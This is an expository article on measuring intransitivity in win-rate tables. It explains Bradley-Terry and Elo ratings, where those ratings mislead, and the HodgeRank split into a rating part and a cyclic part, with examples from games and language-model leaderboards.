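# Measuring intransitivity in win-rate matrices and agent evaluations

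## What does a single rating claim about a table of win rates?

Intransitivity is a rock-paper-scissors pattern among agents, in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A. An agent is anything that can win or lose a comparison, such as a chess player, a Go program, or a language model whose answers a judge compares with another model's. Many such comparisons produce a table with one win rate for every pair. Few people want to read that table, so evaluators usually reduce it to one number per agent, called a rating, and sort the agents by it.

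Arpad Elo, a physicist and chess master, devised the best-known chess ratings, which the US Chess Federation adopted in 1960. Evaluators of AI systems now use similar ratings. Arena, a website where visitors vote between answers from two anonymous language models, ranks the models with the Bradley-Terry model, which Arena's *FAQ* describes as similar to the Elo system. *ArtifactArena* (2026), which compares artifacts made by AI models in pairs, uses Bradley-Terry strengths on Elo's scale as its ratings.

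Ratings let us rank agents and predict how often one should beat another, even if the two have never played. These predictions rest on an assumption about the table that a cycle violates.

### From win rates to log-odds

The win-rate matrix P is a table whose entry p_ij is the probability that agent i beats agent j. Where only game records exist, p_ij is the observed frequency, with a draw counting as half a win for each side. One side's win is the other's loss, so p_ij + p_ji = 1, and half of the table determines the rest.

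Win rates are awkward to add and subtract. Going from 50 to 60 percent takes a modest edge, while going from 89 to 99 percent means losing one game in a hundred instead of eleven. Most of the theory therefore works with the log-odds matrix X, which has the entries

X_ij = log(p_ij / p_ji),

with natural logarithms. A positive entry means that i is favoured, and zero means an even match. A win rate of 60 percent, or odds of 3 to 2, comes to about 0.4. Swapping the two agents flips the sign, X_ij = -X_ji, and a table in which every entry is minus its mirror image across the diagonal is called skew-symmetric. For three agents the two tables might look like this, side by side:

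| | P: against A | against B | against C | X: against A | against B | against C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.40 | – | 0.60 | -0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.31 | 0.40 | – | -0.8 | -0.4 | 0 |

### What the Bradley-Terry model assumes

The Bradley-Terry model gives each agent one number, r_i, and sets

p_ij = 1 / (1 + exp(-(r_i - r_j))).

In log-odds, this is X_ij = r_i - r_j. The table above satisfies the model, with ratings of 0.4 for A, 0 for B and -0.4 for C. Ernst Zermelo described the model for chess in 1928, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) recounts this history.

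Predictions depend only on the differences between ratings, so each rating list fixes its overall level by convention; *ArtifactArena* uses a mean of 1000. Elo's unit is also a convention. Multiplying r by 400/ln 10, about 174, makes a gap of 400 points correspond to odds of ten to one. On that scale, A's rating is about 70 points higher than B's.

The model's main consequence is that odds multiply along a chain. If A is a 3 to 2 favourite over B, and B is a 3 to 2 favourite over C, then A must be a 9 to 4 favourite over C, which is a win rate of 69 percent. The statistician I. J. Good derived the whole model from this rule in 1955. Anyone who summarises a table with one rating per agent is claiming that the rule holds for every three agents, so that A's odds against C follow exactly from the odds for the other two pairs.

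Hamilton, Tawn and Firth give the same rule in another form. If each pair in a triangle plays once, then under the model the sequence "A beats B, B beats C, C beats A" is exactly as likely as the reverse cycle. In the table above, each cycle has a probability of about 0.11, so cyclic results can occur by chance even when the model is exactly true.

### How Elo ratings move and where they settle

Elo's procedure estimates the ratings one game at a time. After i has played j,

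r_i becomes r_i + K(result - predicted).

The result is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss. The prediction is the Bradley-Terry win probability at the current ratings, and K sets the step size. j's rating moves by the same amount in the opposite direction. With K = 32 on the chess scale, a player rated 1600 has an expected score of 64 percent against a player rated 1500. The favourite gains about 12 points after a win and loses about 20 after a loss.

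Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, derive this rule from a standard way of fitting statistical models. Let s be the result and q the predicted win probability. The log loss of the prediction is

-s log q - (1 - s) log(1 - q),

which is small when q leaned towards what happened and grows without limit as a confident prediction fails. The slope of this loss with respect to r_i works out to q - s. Gradient descent means taking a step against the slope, and such a step adds K(s - q) to r_i, which is Elo's update (K absorbs the change of scale). "Online" means that the procedure takes a step after each game as it arrives, without going back over the whole record. Elo is online gradient descent on the Bradley-Terry log loss.

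Seen this way, Elo can be sensible even if the Bradley-Terry model is false. Tang, Wang and Jin (2025), in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, point to a guarantee from online gradient descent that, given enough games and suitable step sizes, Elo's average loss approaches that of the best fixed set of ratings chosen in hindsight. But if even those ratings predict badly, the guarantee doesn't ensure that Elo will do better.

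As for where the ratings settle, an agent's rating drifts upwards as long as the agent wins more than predicted, and downwards as long as it wins less. The drift stops once the surpluses against some opponents cancel the shortfalls against others. Balduzzi and colleagues state this as a condition on rows. If every pair counts equally, the ratings are stationary exactly when, for every agent i,

the sum of the observed p_ij over all opponents j = the sum of the predicted p_ij over all opponents j.

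Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024) prove in *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* that exactly one set of ratings satisfies the condition, apart from the arbitrary constant, provided that the schedule links all the agents. If some pairs meet more often than others, each term in the sums is weighted by how often that pair meets. Ratings that change after every game fluctuate around this solution without settling on it. For these ratings, Angelopoulos, Jordan and Tibshirani (2025) prove a long-run version of the condition in *Gradient Equilibrium in Online Learning*. With a constant K, each agent's average predicted win rate approaches its average actual win rate over the games it played, whatever process produced the results. They demonstrate this on human votes between language models.

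### Many tables, one set of ratings

The row-sum condition concerns totals and puts no constraint on any single pair. Very different tables can therefore lead to the same ratings. Here is the earlier table again, next to a second one with the same row sums:

| | First table | Second table | Predicted from ratings, both tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| B beats C | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
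| A beats C | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Row sum of A | 1.29 | 1.29 | 1.29 |
| Row sum of B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Row sum of C | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

The second table contains a cycle, since C beats A 56 percent of the time. The two populations would look identical on a leaderboard, with A first, C last and 70 Elo points between neighbours. But in the second population every prediction is off by 25 percentage points, and the predicted favourite between A and C is wrong. The test that compares the two directions of a triangle shows the difference, because "A beats B, B beats C, C beats A" is about forty times as likely as its reverse in the second population.

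Hamilton, Tawn and Firth explain why Bradley-Terry ratings cannot show the direction of a cycle. Suppose A beat B, B beat C and C beat A. If all three results are reversed, each agent still has one win. Given who played whom, the likelihood under the Bradley-Terry model depends on the results only through each agent's total wins, so both records produce the same ratings. Bühlmann and Huber showed the converse in 1963, that if win totals hold all the information about the agents' strengths, the model must be Bradley-Terry.

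A Bradley-Terry model can be fitted to almost any table of win rates, so a list of ratings is no evidence that the table itself follows the model. *To stay discovered* (Aldous and Kolesnik, 2018) discusses a theorem that essentially every possible set of row sums is also the set of row sums of some Bradley-Terry table. The exceptions are extreme cases, such as a group of agents that wins every game against all the others. Of all the tables with the given row sums, the Bradley-Terry table has the greatest entropy, so it is roughly the one that assumes least beyond the totals. That makes it a fair default for someone who knows only the totals, but an evaluator with the whole table has more information.

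Rock-paper-scissors is the extreme case. Rock always beats scissors and always loses to paper, so its row sum is 1 + 0 = 1, and the other two have the same sum. Equal ratings satisfy the condition and predict a win rate of 0.5 for every pair. Three agents that settled every game by tossing a coin would earn the same ratings, even though every result between rock, paper and scissors is certain in advance.

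### Transitive and additive

People often run together two properties of a table that are worth keeping apart. A table is transitive if its favourites fit one order: whenever i is favoured over j and j over k, i is also favoured over k. This concerns only the signs in the log-odds matrix. A table is additive if

X_ij + X_jk = X_ik

for all triples of agents, which also constrains the sizes. It is the multiplication rule for odds, written in logarithms. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that ratings can reproduce a table exactly if and only if the table is additive.

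Every additive table is transitive, because the sum of two positive numbers is positive. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2023) emphasise in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* that a transitive table need not be additive. Suppose that A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each 60 percent of the time. This table is transitive, but additivity would require A to beat C 69 percent of the time, so no ratings fit it. Elo predicts 57, 57 and 63 percent, which gets the order right but all three win rates wrong. Ratings can therefore mislead even when there is no cycle, and with other transitive tables they can get the order wrong too.

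Statisticians also distinguish weak, moderate and strong stochastic transitivity, which apply when i beats j and j beats k at least half the time. The weak grade requires i to beat k at least half the time. The moderate grade requires i's win rate against k to be at least the smaller of the other two win rates, and the strong grade requires it to be at least the larger. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012) notes that the Bradley-Terry model satisfies the strong grade. The table with 60 percent everywhere also satisfies it, so even strong transitivity does not imply additivity.

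### Counting numbers

A rating list for n agents contains n - 1 free numbers, because its zero point is arbitrary. The table it summarises has n(n-1)/2 pairs. For three agents that is two numbers against three, and the gap grows quickly as agents are added. The final round of *ArtifactArena* played every pairing of 59 champions, each the best artifact of one model in one software setup. Their ratings contain 58 free numbers, while their table has 1,711 entries that could in principle vary independently. In the geometric terms of Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan, the additive tables form a flat subspace of n - 1 dimensions inside a space of n(n-1)/2 dimensions.

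Ratings can be adequate even though they have far fewer free parameters than the table has entries. If the champions differ only in a single strength, 58 numbers reproduce all 1,711 entries, and the other 1,653 dimensions contain only noise. If the champions have specialities and blind spots, those dimensions may contain a good deal more, and we can measure how much by splitting the log-odds matrix into a rating part and a cyclic part. How much of the table the n ratings reproduce therefore has to be measured for each population of agents.

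## When does a single rating mislead?

Tang and colleagues prove that when every pair meets equally often, Elo ends up ranking agents by their average win rate. This average can order two agents differently from their head-to-head results, and it depends on which opponents are included. Either problem can put the wrong agent on top unless the table is additive, in which case the ratings reproduce every entry.

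### The wrong order without a cycle

Bertrand and colleagues describe a family of three-player tables that Elo can misorder although they contain no cycle. Player 1 beats each of the others with probability γ, and player 2 beats player 3 with probability δ, both above one half. The true order is therefore 1, 2, 3. Here is the table for γ = 0.55 and δ = 0.95, with Elo ratings to the nearest 5 points and player 3 at zero:

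| | against 1 | against 2 | against 3 | Row sum | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | – | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.10 | 155 |
| Player 2 | 0.45 | – | 0.95 | 1.40 | 230 |
| Player 3 | 0.45 | 0.05 | – | 0.50 | 0 |

Elo rates player 2 above player 1, even though player 1 beats everyone. It predicts that player 2 wins 61 percent of their games, but player 2 actually wins 45 percent. Player 2 loses narrowly to player 1 and beats player 3 by a wide margin, and the row sum gives both results equal weight.

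The error appears whenever player 2's row sum, 1 - γ + δ, exceeds player 1's, 2γ. That happens when δ > 3γ - 1, so with γ = 0.55, player 2 needs to beat player 3 more than 65 percent of the time. If γ is above two thirds, no value of δ can cause the error. The risk arises when the favourite has a narrow edge over everybody, such as a cautious player who draws most games and seldom loses, and a rival has a large edge over weak opponents.

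Strong stochastic transitivity rules this out. Under that condition, the better of two agents also does at least as well against every third agent, so its average cannot be lower. Tang and colleagues show that Elo then recovers the true order if pairings are uniform and there are enough games. The table breaks the condition because player 2 wins 95 percent of its games against player 3, while player 1 wins only 55 percent. The table does satisfy moderate stochastic transitivity, so that weaker condition is not enough.

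### Ratings depend on who plays whom

Real schedules are rarely uniform, and Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan prove that, unless the table is additive, at least two schedules make Elo settle around different ratings.

The proof uses schedules in which exactly one chain of opponents connects any two agents. On such a schedule, the ratings can match the log-odds of every pair that plays, so the rating gap between any two agents is the sum of the log-odds along the chain between them. If the table is additive, every chain between the same two agents gives the same sum. Otherwise, some pair of agents has two chains with different sums, and schedules built around those chains give the pair different rating gaps.

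The three players above make a convenient example. Their win rates stay fixed, and only the pairings change:

| Pairs that play | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three, equally often | 155 | 230 | 0 |
| 1–2 and 2–3 | 545 | 510 | 0 |
| 1–3 and 2–3 | 35 | 510 | 0 |
| 1–2 and 1–3 | 35 | 0 | 0 |

Player 1 leads by 35 points on the second schedule and trails by 475 on the third. Less extreme schedules can also reverse the order. If players 1 and 2 meet four times as often as each of the other pairs, Elo gives them equal ratings. If they meet more often, player 1 comes first.

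When agents form a true cycle, the schedule can determine their ranking. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70 percent of the time. If A and C never play each other, A ranks first. If A and B never play, B ranks first, and if B and C never play, C does. Such cycles occur among game-playing programs. Balduzzi and colleagues discuss one between two versions of AlphaGo and the Go program Zen.

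Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan define the "Elotope" of a table as the set of all ratings that some schedule can produce. The Elotope is a single point if the table is additive and contains infinitely many points otherwise.

When a rating model is false, its estimates converge to the closest table of win probabilities that the model allows, as *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) recalls. Closeness is measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence, the extra log loss from predicting with the model's probabilities instead of the true ones. Each game adds to that loss, so pairs that play more often have more influence on the fit. A complete and balanced schedule gives every pair equal weight, so the ratings have a clear meaning even when the model is false.

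Matchmaking makes the problem worse because many platforms use ratings to choose opponents of similar strength, so the ratings and the schedule affect each other. Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan note that ratings may fail to converge under such adaptive pairing, and their result suggests this is because every change of schedule moves the point that the ratings are approaching. Tang and colleagues add that under arbitrary matchmaking Elo can misorder even a strongly transitive table, with unlimited games and ever smaller steps. In one of their simulations it misordered players whose ratings were confidently far apart, so narrow error bars don't guarantee that the order is right.

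### Copies of an agent

An evaluator can also change the average by changing who enters. Balduzzi and colleagues illustrate this with a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each about 99 percent of the time. With one copy of each agent, all three get the same rating. Now enter C a second time under another name, and let every pair play equally often. B has gained an opponent that it nearly always beats, while A has gained one that it nearly always loses to:

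| | Row sum | Elo rating, relative to C |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.01 | -90 |
| B | 1.99 | +90 |
| Each copy of C | 1.50 | 0 |

No agent has become stronger, yet B's rating is now about 180 points higher than A's. Elo therefore predicts that B beats A 74 percent of the time, but A actually wins 99 games out of 100. Adding more copies of C widens the gap between A and B. B's lead over C approaches 800 points, the lead B would have if it were rated only on its games against C.

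Adding a copy of agent C has the same effect as an uneven schedule. The two copies get the same rating, so Elo correctly predicts the games between them and those games don't affect the fit. The remaining games are equivalent to a schedule in which C plays everybody else twice as often. Copies therefore don't affect the ratings when the table is additive. Contrary to a common complaint, players can't inflate their Elo by beating weak opponents if the Bradley-Terry model holds, because an easy win then raises a rating only as much as the model says it should. An agent's rating is inflated when it beats opponents by more than the difference in ratings predicts.

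Language model leaderboards often contain near copies because developers enter several versions of one model. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) reports a simulation that starts with eight agents and adds eight slightly altered clones. The tested methods' ranking errors generally rose, although sixteen agents are also harder to rank than eight.

Duplicated questions can distort a leaderboard too. In *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025) compared 17 language models on 500 prompts, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge. They then added redundant copies of prompts on which the top-rated model, also Gemini 1.5 Pro, did badly. After 250 copies, the model had fallen well down the Elo ranking. Unlike copied agents, extra prompts change the win rates themselves, so they can reorder the models even if the table is additive before and after.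 *Deviation Ratings* (2025) uses the term "clone attack" for deliberate skewing of this sort. Rating methods that ignore copies are meant to resist it.

### Elo and the Condorcet winner

An agent that is favoured against every other agent is called a Condorcet winner. Player 1 in the 0.55/0.95 table is one. Many tables have no Condorcet winner, but where one exists it has an obvious claim to first place, and Elo does not always rank it first.

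*Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with five voters and three agents. Two voters rank A first, B second and C third, while the other three rank C first, A second and B third. C beats both A and B by three votes to two, so C is the Condorcet winner. But A beats B on all five votes. A therefore wins seven of its ten comparisons and C only six, and Elo rates A first, about 50 points ahead of C.

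*A Propos of Soft Condorcet Optimization and The Elo Rating System*, a working note by Diaz, one of the paper's co-authors, traces this to the row-sum condition. When every pair has the same number of comparisons, two agents with equal win totals get equal ratings, regardless of their results against each other. In another five-vote example, C beats both A and B by three to two, while A beats B by four to one. A and C have six wins each, so Elo rates them equally, although a majority prefers C to A.

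The log loss helps to explain why a lopsided result can outweigh a narrow one. C beat each opponent three to two, which fits a lead of only about 70 Elo points, and a larger lead would increase the loss on the two votes C lost. A beat B five to nil, so the loss on those votes keeps falling as A's lead grows. Minimizing the total loss therefore places A well above B, with C in between.

Lanctot and colleagues replace the log loss with a smoothed count of the votes that a ranking gets wrong. Write n_ab for the number of votes that prefer a to b, and s for the logistic function of r_a - r_b. The pair then contributes

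n_ab (1 - s) + n_ba s = n_ab - (n_ab - n_ba) s.

If a has a majority against b, raising r_a always lowers this term. A Condorcet winner has a majority against everyone, so the best solution gives it the highest permitted rating. These ratings only order the agents, whereas Elo ratings also estimate win rates. The new loss is harder to minimise, since it can have several local minima. Even so, on a public archive of voting data, ordinary gradient descent ranked the Condorcet winner first in at least 92 percent of the cases that had one, in every size group up to 500 candidates.

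Whether A's first place is a mistake depends on the purpose of the ranking. A sports league with a fixed list of teams awards the title on total results, and a team that narrowly beats every rival may finish second without anyone objecting. The case for the Condorcet winner is stronger when someone must choose one agent over another, as users of language models do. A Condorcet winner also remains the Condorcet winner when a copy of a losing agent is added, while the copy can change the order of the totals.

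### The case for Elo

Elo takes little computation, since each game changes only two ratings, and it works with records too sparse for a maximum-likelihood fit. *Estimation of partial rankings from sparse, noisy comparisons* (2025) notes that maximum-likelihood ratings exist only if the network of matches is strongly connected, meaning that a chain of wins leads from each player to every other. An unbeaten player violates this condition, and that player's fitted rating would increase without limit. Elo changes ratings in finite steps, so it still gives the player a usable rating, though the rating depends on K and on how many games the player has played.

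Sparse data also help Elo against richer models. Tang and colleagues tested the Bradley-Terry model on records from chess, Go, tennis, Scrabble, StarCraft, Hearthstone, the board game Renju and Chatbot Arena, as Arena was then called. They rejected it on all eight. They then asked several systems to predict each next result, among them Elo, two close relatives that also rank players by one main rating (Glicko and TrueSkill), a version of Elo with several numbers per player, and a simple record of each pair's past win rate. Here are some of the average log losses, on which lower is better and a coin toss scores 0.693:

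| | Elo | Several numbers per player | Past win rate of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renju | 0.604 | 0.611 | 0.669 |
| Tennis | 0.624 | 0.637 | 0.682 |
| StarCraft | 0.571 | 0.583 | 0.675 |
| Chatbot Arena | 0.6607 | 0.6611 | 0.6619 |
| Hearthstone | 0.690 | 0.685 | 0.685 |

Elo or one of its two relatives did best on seven of the eight datasets. The exception was Hearthstone, a card game. Its "players" were 27 types of deck with about 4,600 games each, while the Renju, tennis and StarCraft players averaged between 39 and 53 games.

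The loss of any such system has two parts. One is the error that would remain with the best possible parameters. The other, called regret, is the extra error from not having found those parameters yet. A model with more parameters can reduce the first part, but it has more to learn, so its regret is higher. For Elo, the average regret falls at least as fast as the square root of the number of players divided by the number of games. Tang and colleagues tested this trade-off on simulated games from transitive tables that violate the Bradley-Terry model. Elo did well when there were few games per player, but models with more parameters could overtake it as the number of games grew.

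Bertrand and colleagues reached a less flattering result under different conditions. They started from tables of known win rates, hid a fifth of the pairs and asked each model to fill them in. There was little or no noise from individual games, so a simple model had less of an advantage. In one series they mixed an additive table with a purely cyclic one, in log-odds. Elo's typical (root-mean-square) error on the hidden win rates was:

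| Weight of the cyclic table | Typical error of Elo |
|---|---|
| 0 | practically none |
| 0.25 | 10 percentage points |
| 0.50 | 19 percentage points |
| 0.75 | 25 percentage points |
| 1 | 28 percentage points |

Elo predicts well when results are close to additive, or when there is too little data to support a better model. A good score on sparse data is therefore only weak evidence that the results are close to additive.

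Using a single rating can also make rankings only slightly worse. Lanctot and colleagues tried to predict the finishing order in Diplomacy, a seven-player strategy game, using 31,049 online games among 52,958 people. Elo misordered an average of 8.34 of the 21 pairs of players in a game, compared with 8.05 to 8.10 for their own methods. In a simulated tournament, Elo came about as close to the true order as their method when the schedule was random, but it did worse when the schedule grouped agents of similar skill.

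### Prediction, ranking and selection

How well ratings predict results depends on the size of the misfit for the pairs that will actually play. Reversing the order of two nearly equal agents adds little error, and an uneven schedule may even help if future games follow the same schedule. The predictions are less reliable for pairs that seldom or never meet. If players 1 and 2 in the earlier example play only player 3, the ratings fit both match-ups exactly but predict that player 2 would beat player 1 about 94 percent of the time, when the true figure is 45 percent. Testing the ratings on new games between pairs that have already played would never reveal this error, so an evaluator who needs predictions for unseen pairs should hold out every game between some pairs.

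Small errors matter more for ranking because a difference of a few points can decide first place. An evaluator can remove much of the schedule's influence by having every pair play equally often, which is feasible for programs but seldom for people. Even with a balanced schedule, adding copies of an agent can distort the ratings, and a Condorcet winner may not come first. Two leaderboards with different entrants may rank the same two agents differently, even with unlimited data.

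A single rating is riskiest when it is used to select agents during training, because each selection changes the population on which the next ratings depend. Balduzzi and colleagues warn about population-based training, which trains many agents in parallel and replaces weak ones with modified copies of strong ones. In the cycle with two copies of C, for example, B has the highest rating and A the lowest, so a selector would copy B and discard A. But A is the only agent that beats B, so without A nothing in the population could expose B's weakness, and B's rating would look secure.

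Selecting models by an average can also do harm when there are no cycles. Liu and colleagues simulated models with several independent skills and prompts that each call for some mixture of them. Every round added a new model designed to earn the highest Elo rating. Over 32 trials, the models' skills became steadily less varied, because the quickest way to raise a rating was to improve whichever skill the initial prompts favoured. Adding prompts that best separated the existing models, a common way to choose test questions, made the narrowing worse. In this simulation, a model's average advantage over another is exactly the difference between their scores, so one number per model describes these comparisons perfectly. The models still specialise because the score rewards each skill in proportion to how often the prompts call for it.

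## How is a table of win rates split into a rating part and a cyclic part?

HodgeRank splits the log-odds matrix X into two tables that add up to it. One contains differences between ratings, and the other contains what no set of ratings can reproduce. Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2010) developed the method in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* to rank films, web pages and other items that people compare or score. It is named after Hodge theory, a branch of geometry. A related rule in physics separates a flow of water into a part that runs from sources to drains and a part that only circulates.

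When every pair has played, an agent's rating is the average of its row in X. Subtracting each pair's rating difference from its entry in X leaves the cyclic part.

### Results as flows on a graph

We can draw the agents as a graph, with a point for each agent and an edge between any two that have played each other. The edge between i and j has the value X_ij in the direction from i to j, and X_ji = -X_ij in the other direction. Jiang and colleagues call such a set of values an edge flow. An electric current changes sign in the same way when we reverse the direction of measurement. Every skew-symmetric table is an edge flow, and vice versa.

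Three operations from vector calculus carry over to these flows:

| Operation | Starts from | Produces | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | a rating for each agent | a number for each pair | r_i - r_j |
| Divergence | a number for each pair | a number for each agent | sum of X_ij over all opponents j |
| Curl | a number for each pair | a number for each triangle | X_ij + X_jk + X_ki |

(Jiang and colleagues define the gradient as r_j - r_i, so some of their formulas have a minus sign that is absent here.)

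An agent's divergence is the sum of its row in X, which is its total advantage over its opponents. The curl measures how far the entries for three agents are from being additive. For the additive table in the first section, the curl is 0.4 + 0.4 - 0.8 = 0.

The curl of a gradient is always zero, because

(r_i - r_j) + (r_j - r_k) + (r_k - r_i) = 0.

Ratings work like the heights of towns. A hiker who visits three towns and returns to the first climbs exactly as much as they descend, and rating differences around a loop of three agents cancel in the same way. Curl is what remains when the differences measured from win rates don't cancel around a loop, which means that no set of ratings could have produced them.

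### Fitting the ratings

HodgeRank chooses the ratings whose differences come closest to X in the sense of least squares. It minimises

the sum over all pairs of (X_ij - (r_i - r_j))².

At the minimum, the slope with respect to each r_i is zero, which gives one condition per agent:

the sum over all opponents j of (X_ij - (r_i - r_j)) = 0.

In other words, the errors in each row must cancel. To solve this for a full round robin, fix the arbitrary level by making the ratings add up to zero. The sum of r_i - r_j over all n agents is then simply n r_i, so

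r_i = (1/n) × the sum of X_ij over all j.

The diagonal entry X_ii counts as zero, and the divisor is n although each agent has only n - 1 opponents. The rating part has entries r_i - r_j, and the cyclic part has entries X_ij - (r_i - r_j).

Balduzzi and colleagues give a second formula for the cyclic part, which explains where it comes from. Its entry for i and j is

(1/n) × the sum over all agents k of (X_ij + X_jk + X_ki).

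Each term is the curl of a triangle that contains i and j, except the two terms where k is i or j, which are zero. So the cyclic entry for a pair is large when comparisons through many third agents differ from the direct result in the same direction, and zero when those differences cancel.

Because these are logarithms, adding the two parts multiplies the odds. The odds of i beating j equal the odds predicted from the ratings times a correction from the cyclic part. The win rates themselves don't add up this way.

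The same formula works for an unlimited population of strategies. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026), which applies the split to preferences for aligning language models, represents each strategy by a vector and replaces the row average with the expected result against a randomly drawn opponent. Each strategy's remainder then averages zero over opponents, and this condition makes the split unique. If two sets of ratings both left such remainders, subtracting one split from the other and averaging over opponents would show that the ratings differ only by a constant.

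### Why the two parts are orthogonal

Two tables are orthogonal if multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the products gives zero. Write Z for the cyclic part. Its rows add up to zero, since this was the condition for the best ratings. Now take any ratings s at all, whether or not they fit the data. Counting each pair once,

the sum over pairs of (s_i - s_j) Z_ij = the sum over agents of s_i × (row sum of Z for i) = 0.

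The first step collects the terms that contain s_i, using Z_ji = -Z_ij. So the remainder is orthogonal to every possible table of rating differences, and changing the ratings cannot explain any more of it. Pythagoras' theorem then applies to the squared sizes, where the squared size of a table is the sum of its squared entries with each pair counted once:

squared size of X = squared size of the rating part + squared size of the cyclic part.

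This argument shows that the remainder contains no trace of ratings, but it doesn't yet show that the remainder consists of cycles. Strang, Abbott and Thomas (2020), in *The Network HHD*, prove this with linear algebra. They write the E pairs that have played as one long list f of log-odds and use two matrices:

- G has one row per pair, with 1 in the column of agent i and -1 in the column of agent j. Multiplying it by a list of ratings gives the rating differences, so Gr is a gradient. Its transpose Gᵀ turns f into row sums.
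- C has one row per loop of agents, with entries of 1, -1 and 0, so that Cf contains the sums of the log-odds round the loops.

The first step of the proof is that CG = 0, because rating differences cancel around any loop, just as they do around a triangle. The second step is to show that f comes from ratings if all its loop sums are zero. To find the ratings, we choose just enough pairs to connect all the agents without forming a loop. As in the earlier argument about schedules, ratings can match the log-odds of all these pairs. Each remaining pair forms exactly one loop with the chosen pairs. Since that loop's sum is zero, the ratings also match the remaining pair's log-odds. The tables that come from ratings are therefore exactly those with zero loop sums.

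Third, a standard theorem says that any list f splits in exactly one way into a piece of the form Gr and an orthogonal piece whose row sums are all zero. The same theorem, applied to C, says that everything orthogonal to the tables with zero loop sums is a combination of the rows of C. These rows are the loops themselves. Hence

f = Gr + Cᵀv,

where v contains one number per loop, for how strongly the results circulate round it. If C includes only as many loops as are needed to build all the others, v is unique too. *Hodge Laplacians on Graphs* (2015) makes the general point that a large part of Hodge theory is the linear algebra of two matrices whose product is zero. Here they are C and G.

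Strang and colleagues also describe the two parts in terms of betting. They call an additive table arbitrage-free, because nobody can expect to profit by betting on a cycle of results in one direction rather than the other. They call a table with zero row sums favourite-free. In such a table, an agent that plays each opponent once is as likely to win all its games as to lose them all. Every tournament combines one table of each kind.

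### A worked example

Suppose that A, B and C beat each other in a cycle with log-odds of 1, and that each of them beats D with log-odds of 2. In win rates, these are 73 and 88 percent. The log-odds matrix and its row averages are:

| | against A | against B | against C | against D | Row sum | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | -1 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| B | -1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
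| C | 1 | -1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| D | -2 | -2 | -2 | 0 | -6 | -1.5 |

Subtracting the rating differences from the log-odds gives the cyclic part:

| Pair | Win rate | Log-odds | Rating part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 0.73 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B beats C | 0.73 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C beats A | 0.73 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A beats D | 0.88 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| B beats D | 0.88 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| C beats D | 0.88 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
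| Sum of squares | | 15 | 12 | 3 |

The cyclic share is 3/15, or 20 percent. The ratings explain the other 80 percent, but this doesn't mean the ranking is sound, because all of it comes from D's defeats. The ratings don't help in choosing between the top three, A, B and C. They predict an even match for every pair, while the actual favourite wins 73 percent of the games.

The curls give the same total. The triangle ABC has a curl of 3. Each of the three triangles that contain D has a curl of size 1; for A, B and D, for instance, it is 1 + 2 - 2. These triangles are not additive, even though the cyclic part is zero for every game against D, because each of them contains one game from the cycle. For a full round robin,

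squared size of the cyclic part = (1/n) × the sum of the squared curls of all triangles,

which here is (9 + 1 + 1 + 1)/4 = 3.

### The cyclic share

Jiang and colleagues call the cyclic share the cyclicity ratio. They want every ranking to come with a "certificate of reliability", which the size of the remainder provides. A small remainder means the ratings account for most of the variation in the table, but if the remainder is large, they argue, there is no reason to regard the ratings as more informative than the cycles.

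The share separates tables that Elo ratings cannot. Here it is for some three-agent tables from the earlier sections:

| A beats B | B beats C | A beats C | Cyclic share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0% |
| 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.44 | 76% |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 11% |
| 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.55 | 33% |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 100% |

The first two tables have identical Elo ratings. One is entirely additive, while three quarters of the other is cyclic.

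The third and fourth tables have cyclic parts although they contain no cycle. The name "cyclic part" is slightly misleading, because this part measures departures from additivity, which can be large even in a transitive table. Strang and colleagues give the example of A beating B and B beating C 99 percent of the time, while A beats C only 51 percent of the time. This table is transitive, yet its cyclic part has a size of about 5.3 (the square root of its squared size), compared with 0.07 for a true cycle in which every favourite wins 51 percent of the time.

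Older measures would rank these two tables the other way round. In 1940, Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith proposed counting the triangles in which the favourites form a cycle, which gives zero for the first table and one for the second. The count treats a 51 percent favourite the same as a 99 percent favourite, so a tiny change in one win rate can create or remove a cycle, whereas the size of the cyclic part changes smoothly with the win rates.

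The two approaches do agree on how to handle a table that records only who won. Enter 1 for a win and -1 for a loss. The curl of every triangle is then 3 or -3 if the three results form a cycle, and 1 or -1 otherwise. Since the squared curls of all triangles add up to n times the squared size of the cyclic part, the row sums determine how many cycles there are. Working this out gives Kendall and Babington Smith's formula for the number of cyclic triangles:

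n(n² - 1)/24 - (1/8) × the sum of the squared row sums.

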